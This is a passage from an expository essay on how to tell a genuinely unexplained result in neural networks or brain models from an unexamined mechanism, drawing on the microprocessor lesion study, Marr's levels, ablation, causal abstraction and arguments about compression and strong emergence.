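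"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for just one game. These 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which the three games happen to use differently. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some of them were specifically for running Donkey Kong.

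Other methods were no better. Some transistors switched on much more often at certain levels of screen brightness, but none of those the researchers singled out directly helped set it. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but during Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. A method that reduces all the activity to a few patterns correctly found some that followed the chip's clock and its memory read-write signal, but these patterns revealed little about how the chip computes.

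He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use neuroscientist David Marr's framework, which helps to show what was missing. Marr distinguished what a system computes, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds, and it can do so with decimal or binary numbers and with gears or silicon. Jonas and Kording's methods produced many facts about the parts, but an engineer would explain the processor mainly by its steps. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes its stored numbers or sends a result elsewhere.

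In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a processor and the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains are more variable than processors and contain far more redundancy. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) prefers testing these methods on trained networks, because these networks share more of the brain's basic properties. These are good reasons to doubt that the methods would fail on a brain in the same way. The lesson for unexplained results still holds, because it depends only on respected methods having failed to explain one system whose explanation is known.

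Jonas and Kording also suggested that the effects of disabling a transistor might have been easier to interpret if they had made the chip's program repeat a single operation. A theory would also have helped, they suggested, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Nanda and colleagues had both advantages when they studied modular addition, since their network did only that task and they could recognise the trigonometry in its weights.

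### Checking what there is to explain

Seven tests can help separate a genuine mystery from an unexamined mechanism. They run roughly from least to most demanding, and the later ones are hard to interpret if researchers have skipped the earlier ones.

A sensible first step is to look for the result in the code, the training targets and the interface, which includes whatever prepares the model's input, converts its output or measures its activity. This is how critics found that separate controllers moved the legs of Eon's fly. But finding a likely ingredient doesn't prove it is responsible. Choo's equations for list memory contained both rehearsal and decay, but without neurons they didn't produce the human-like curve he was looking for. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence, because the cause may be in a part of the system that nobody thought to check.

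The next step is to change the measure. If an ability appears suddenly when a test scores whole answers but gradually when it scores each token, there may be no sudden change inside the model to explain. The baseline also matters, because always guessing "no" would have scored well on the largest test of Shiu's fly model. A result that appears under both measures could still be an artefact if they share a flaw, and one that disappears when the measure changes may still matter to users.

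Varying the random seeds and settings then shows how general the result is. Suppose ten networks trained from different starting weights all show an effect. If the recipe produced it only 74% of the time, ten successes in a row would occur in about 5% of attempts, so the true rate is probably higher. For twenty successes in a row, the figure is 86%. In the study of grid cells, one network had unusually high scores, but two others that differed only in their seeds did not. This test can't reveal a mechanism. A result that appears in only one network still has a cause, but the explanation must include something about that network's starting weights or training.

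### Testing a proposed cause

Once researchers suspect that a particular feature produces a result, they can compare the model with a control that lacks it. Dordek's network forms hexagonal patterns without navigating, so navigation isn't necessary for them. A control that doesn't reproduce the result is harder to interpret, because removing one feature can disrupt others. For example, shuffling the fly's wiring may also have left the synapse strength poorly matched to the new wiring. Jin's team reduced this problem by training each comparison network separately.

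Researchers can test a part of the model directly by removing it, which is called ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes necessity from sufficiency in such experiments. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test sufficiency, researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the component's activity from a run that had it, and see whether the behaviour appears.

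A part can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If a network outputs "yes" when either of two neurons is active, and an input activates both, then removing one neuron changes nothing, even though each is sufficient. Someone who removed only one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, and testing every pair would have taken about 6.2 million experiments. Ablation can also mislead because removing a part that everything depends on will destroy the behaviour without explaining it. Researchers can guard against this by removing random parts of the same size for comparison and checking that unrelated abilities survive, as the team studying Claude did.

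A stronger test is to predict a result that nobody has seen. Lindsay describes a cycle in which researchers analyse a network to form a hypothesis about how it works, then design an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the sense of understanding is "at best an unreliable indicator" of how good an explanation is. Varma's team passed this kind of test when they predicted that a network could lose its ability to add if they kept training it on too few examples. But two theories can make the same prediction, and then a success doesn't favour either of them.

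Testing the model's predictions is also the only way to learn whether the brain works as the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) advises scientists to treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world and to test those hypotheses there. Shiu's team did this when they switched on neurons in living flies.

The last test is to rebuild the behaviour from the explanation alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a version called a completeness test, in which researchers replace every internal quantity that the explanation leaves out with a value from a baseline. If the model still behaves the same way, the explanation includes enough to account for the behaviour. Nanda's team did something similar when they kept only five frequencies in their network's scores, and its answers improved.

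Reproducing a behaviour from an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one network describes a language model's internal state in a sentence and another tries to reconstruct the state from that sentence. Suppose the sentence lists the words that trigger the state, then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Replacing this purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. A sentence can therefore recover the state and still be wrong about what the state does. Likewise, a short script could make Eon's fly groom and feed at the right moments, but that wouldn't mean the fly model contains the script.

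Researchers therefore need to combine rebuilding with intervention. Causal abstraction, an idea from Atticus Geiger and colleagues that *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises, requires that changing a step in the explanation have the same effect as making the matching change in the network. For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. If a network represents numbers as angles, replacing the angle for 3 with the angle for 4 should change its answer to 3. The clock and pizza accounts both predict this, so to choose between them, researchers need to change a step where the two accounts differ.

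### The six cases compared

The table shows which tests researchers have applied to the main result in each case. Some covered only part of the result, or a smaller model of the same kind.

| Result | Tests done | What they found | Questions still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaun's memory errors | Code, seeds and settings, control models, ablation | Rehearsal and decay favour opposite ends of a list, and firing limits help to balance them | Brain, and whether the mechanism is the same in the full model |
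| Grid cells in trained networks | Code, measure, seeds and settings, control models, ablation, prediction | The training target sets the spacing, and non-negative firing favours hexagons | Part of the mechanism, part of the origin, brain |
| Fly-like behaviour | Interface, measure, settings, control models, ablation, prediction | The wiring carries feeding and grooming signals, and added controllers produce the movements | How Eon's fly selects actions, the origin of the wiring, most of the brain question |
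| Centaur's choices and brain scores | Input, measure, control models | Past choices account for much of its success at predicting people, and further training raised its brain scores | Mechanism, part of the origin, brain |
| Modular addition | All seven | The network adds with waves at a few frequencies | How it combines its inputs, and why learning is delayed in every case |
| Workspace in Claude | Measuring method, control models, ablation and swapping, prediction | Some answers depend on unspoken concepts in the J-space | How concepts enter it, origin, brain |

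The number of tests run on a model is a poor guide to how much of it has been explained. Researchers have run almost as many on grid cells as on modular addition, but the grid-cell ablations gave conflicting results about whether grid cells or band cells track position. For modular addition, the weights, the activity and the ablations all gave evidence of the same waves. The teams still disagree about one stage of the calculation, but they agree on what the network computes and on most of the steps, which are Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

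Centaur has the largest gap between what researchers could test and what they have tested. The rise in its brain scores counts as an unexamined mechanism until someone switches off its adapters layer by layer and checks its activity against simple features of each trial. For Spaun, the missing experiment is even smaller, since researchers would only have to add a limit to the version without neurons.

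Claude's J-space is different because outsiders can't run experiments on Claude's weights. But they can train small models and watch for a similar structure to form, so the J-space's origin is also an unexamined mechanism. How concepts enter the J-space may be harder to explain, since Gurnee's team found components that relay its contents but not the ones that select them.

The best candidate for a genuine mystery among the six is why many navigation networks fail to form grids when the theory predicts they should. Researchers have checked the code and the measure, varied the settings thousands of times and tested a detailed theory. But they could still compare successful and unsuccessful networks at many points during training, as Nanda's team did with modular addition, so it is too early to say that the available tests have failed.

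The fly model has the strongest evidence on the brain question, even though researchers have explained less of its behaviour than they have of modular addition. Each of its units stands for a particular cell, so an experimenter can activate the same neuron in the model and in a fly. This isn't possible with Centaur or Claude, because their units don't correspond to cells. Grid-like units fall in between, since they resemble a type of cell but don't stand for particular neurons.

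### Results that nobody has explained yet

People can mean three things when they call a result a genuine mystery. The mildest is that nobody has explained it yet. How much we can learn from this depends on how hard people have tried to explain it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes research on the mechanisms of neural networks as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Most of what large networks do is therefore unexplained, mainly because few people have investigated it in detail.

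The timing of Thompson's circuit is a better example of a mystery in this sense. The investigators had a specific question, tested several answers and rejected them. Nobody concluded that physics couldn't explain the circuit, and one good measurement of charge on the chip might have answered their question.

### Results with no short explanation

A result might also have an explanation that is too long for anyone to follow. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this is true of networks that do complicated things. They estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games. A rule that eliminated half of them would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, so a player could learn many such rules and still have nearly everything left to learn. People can also recognise around 30,000 kinds of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. If a network has to store facts like these, Lillicrap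 and Kording expect that the more kinds of problem it can solve, the harder it will be to compress.

A counting argument shows that some things have no short description. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, but only 1,023 strings shorter than 10 bits. If each short string can describe only one long one, fewer than one in a thousand of the 20-bit strings can have a description less than half their length. By the same argument, most sets of network weights chosen at random have no description much shorter than a full list.

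However, trained weights are not random, so the argument doesn't settle the matter. In the extreme case of the network that learned modular addition, a short program and a random seed are enough to recreate every weight, because the training examples follow a simple rule. Yet this description doesn't reveal the waves. People need a description that lets them work out what the network will do, and a short description doesn't necessarily do that.

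In reply to the pessimists, Lindsay accepts that a given trained network may have no satisfying description, but she thinks it reasonable to expect a description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. She expects the same of brains, and asks what would make them any different if networks can't be understood. If extensive analysis did show that simple accounts are mostly unattainable, she says, neuroscientists should treat that as a finding worth reflecting on.

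Her claim is modest enough for Lillicrap and Kording to accept. The compressed image-recognition networks they describe are far shorter than the originals but still mean nothing to a human reader. The disagreement is over whether a description can also be readable. *From Approximation to Emergence* says a useful explanation must follow the computation the model actually uses, be simple enough for a person to inspect, and work beyond the examples on which researchers found it. A full list of weights meets only the first and last requirements, while a label for one neuron may meet only the second.

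Proving that a network has no short explanation would be very hard. Mathematicians have shown that no program can find the length of the shortest description for every string, so a failed attempt at compression proves only that one method failed. The length of an explanation also depends on what people want to explain. A network that recognises thousands of objects might need a very long description, even if one of its odd mistakes might have a cause that can be stated in a sentence.

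### Results that nobody could explain

The most radical meaning of "cannot be explained" is that the result is strongly emergent, so nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts. This is false for a model that runs on a computer, because anyone could in principle work out the output by hand. That calculation would be a deduction, though it might not provide understanding.

Strong emergence is at least possible for a physical system such as a brain, but the seven tests can't establish it. Even if anyone can reproduce a result, it survives every change of measure and setting, and years of ablations have failed to explain it, those failures rule out only the explanations that people tried. Strong emergence is a claim about every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of, so no number of failures could confirm it, though a single successful deduction would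 refute it.

An engineer who knew the function of every cell in Thompson's circuit and the path of every wire could not have deduced that the unconnected cells mattered. If the wiring diagram had amounted to complete knowledge of the parts, the circuit would have met the definition of strong emergence. But the diagram left out the physical influence of one cell on its neighbour. Anyone who claims that a result can't be deduced from the parts would first have to show that their description of the parts is complete. No experiment can prove that, although one can reveal an omission.

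Chalmers bases his case for strong emergence on arguments about consciousness, not failed experiments, so people can accept or reject it without testing a network.
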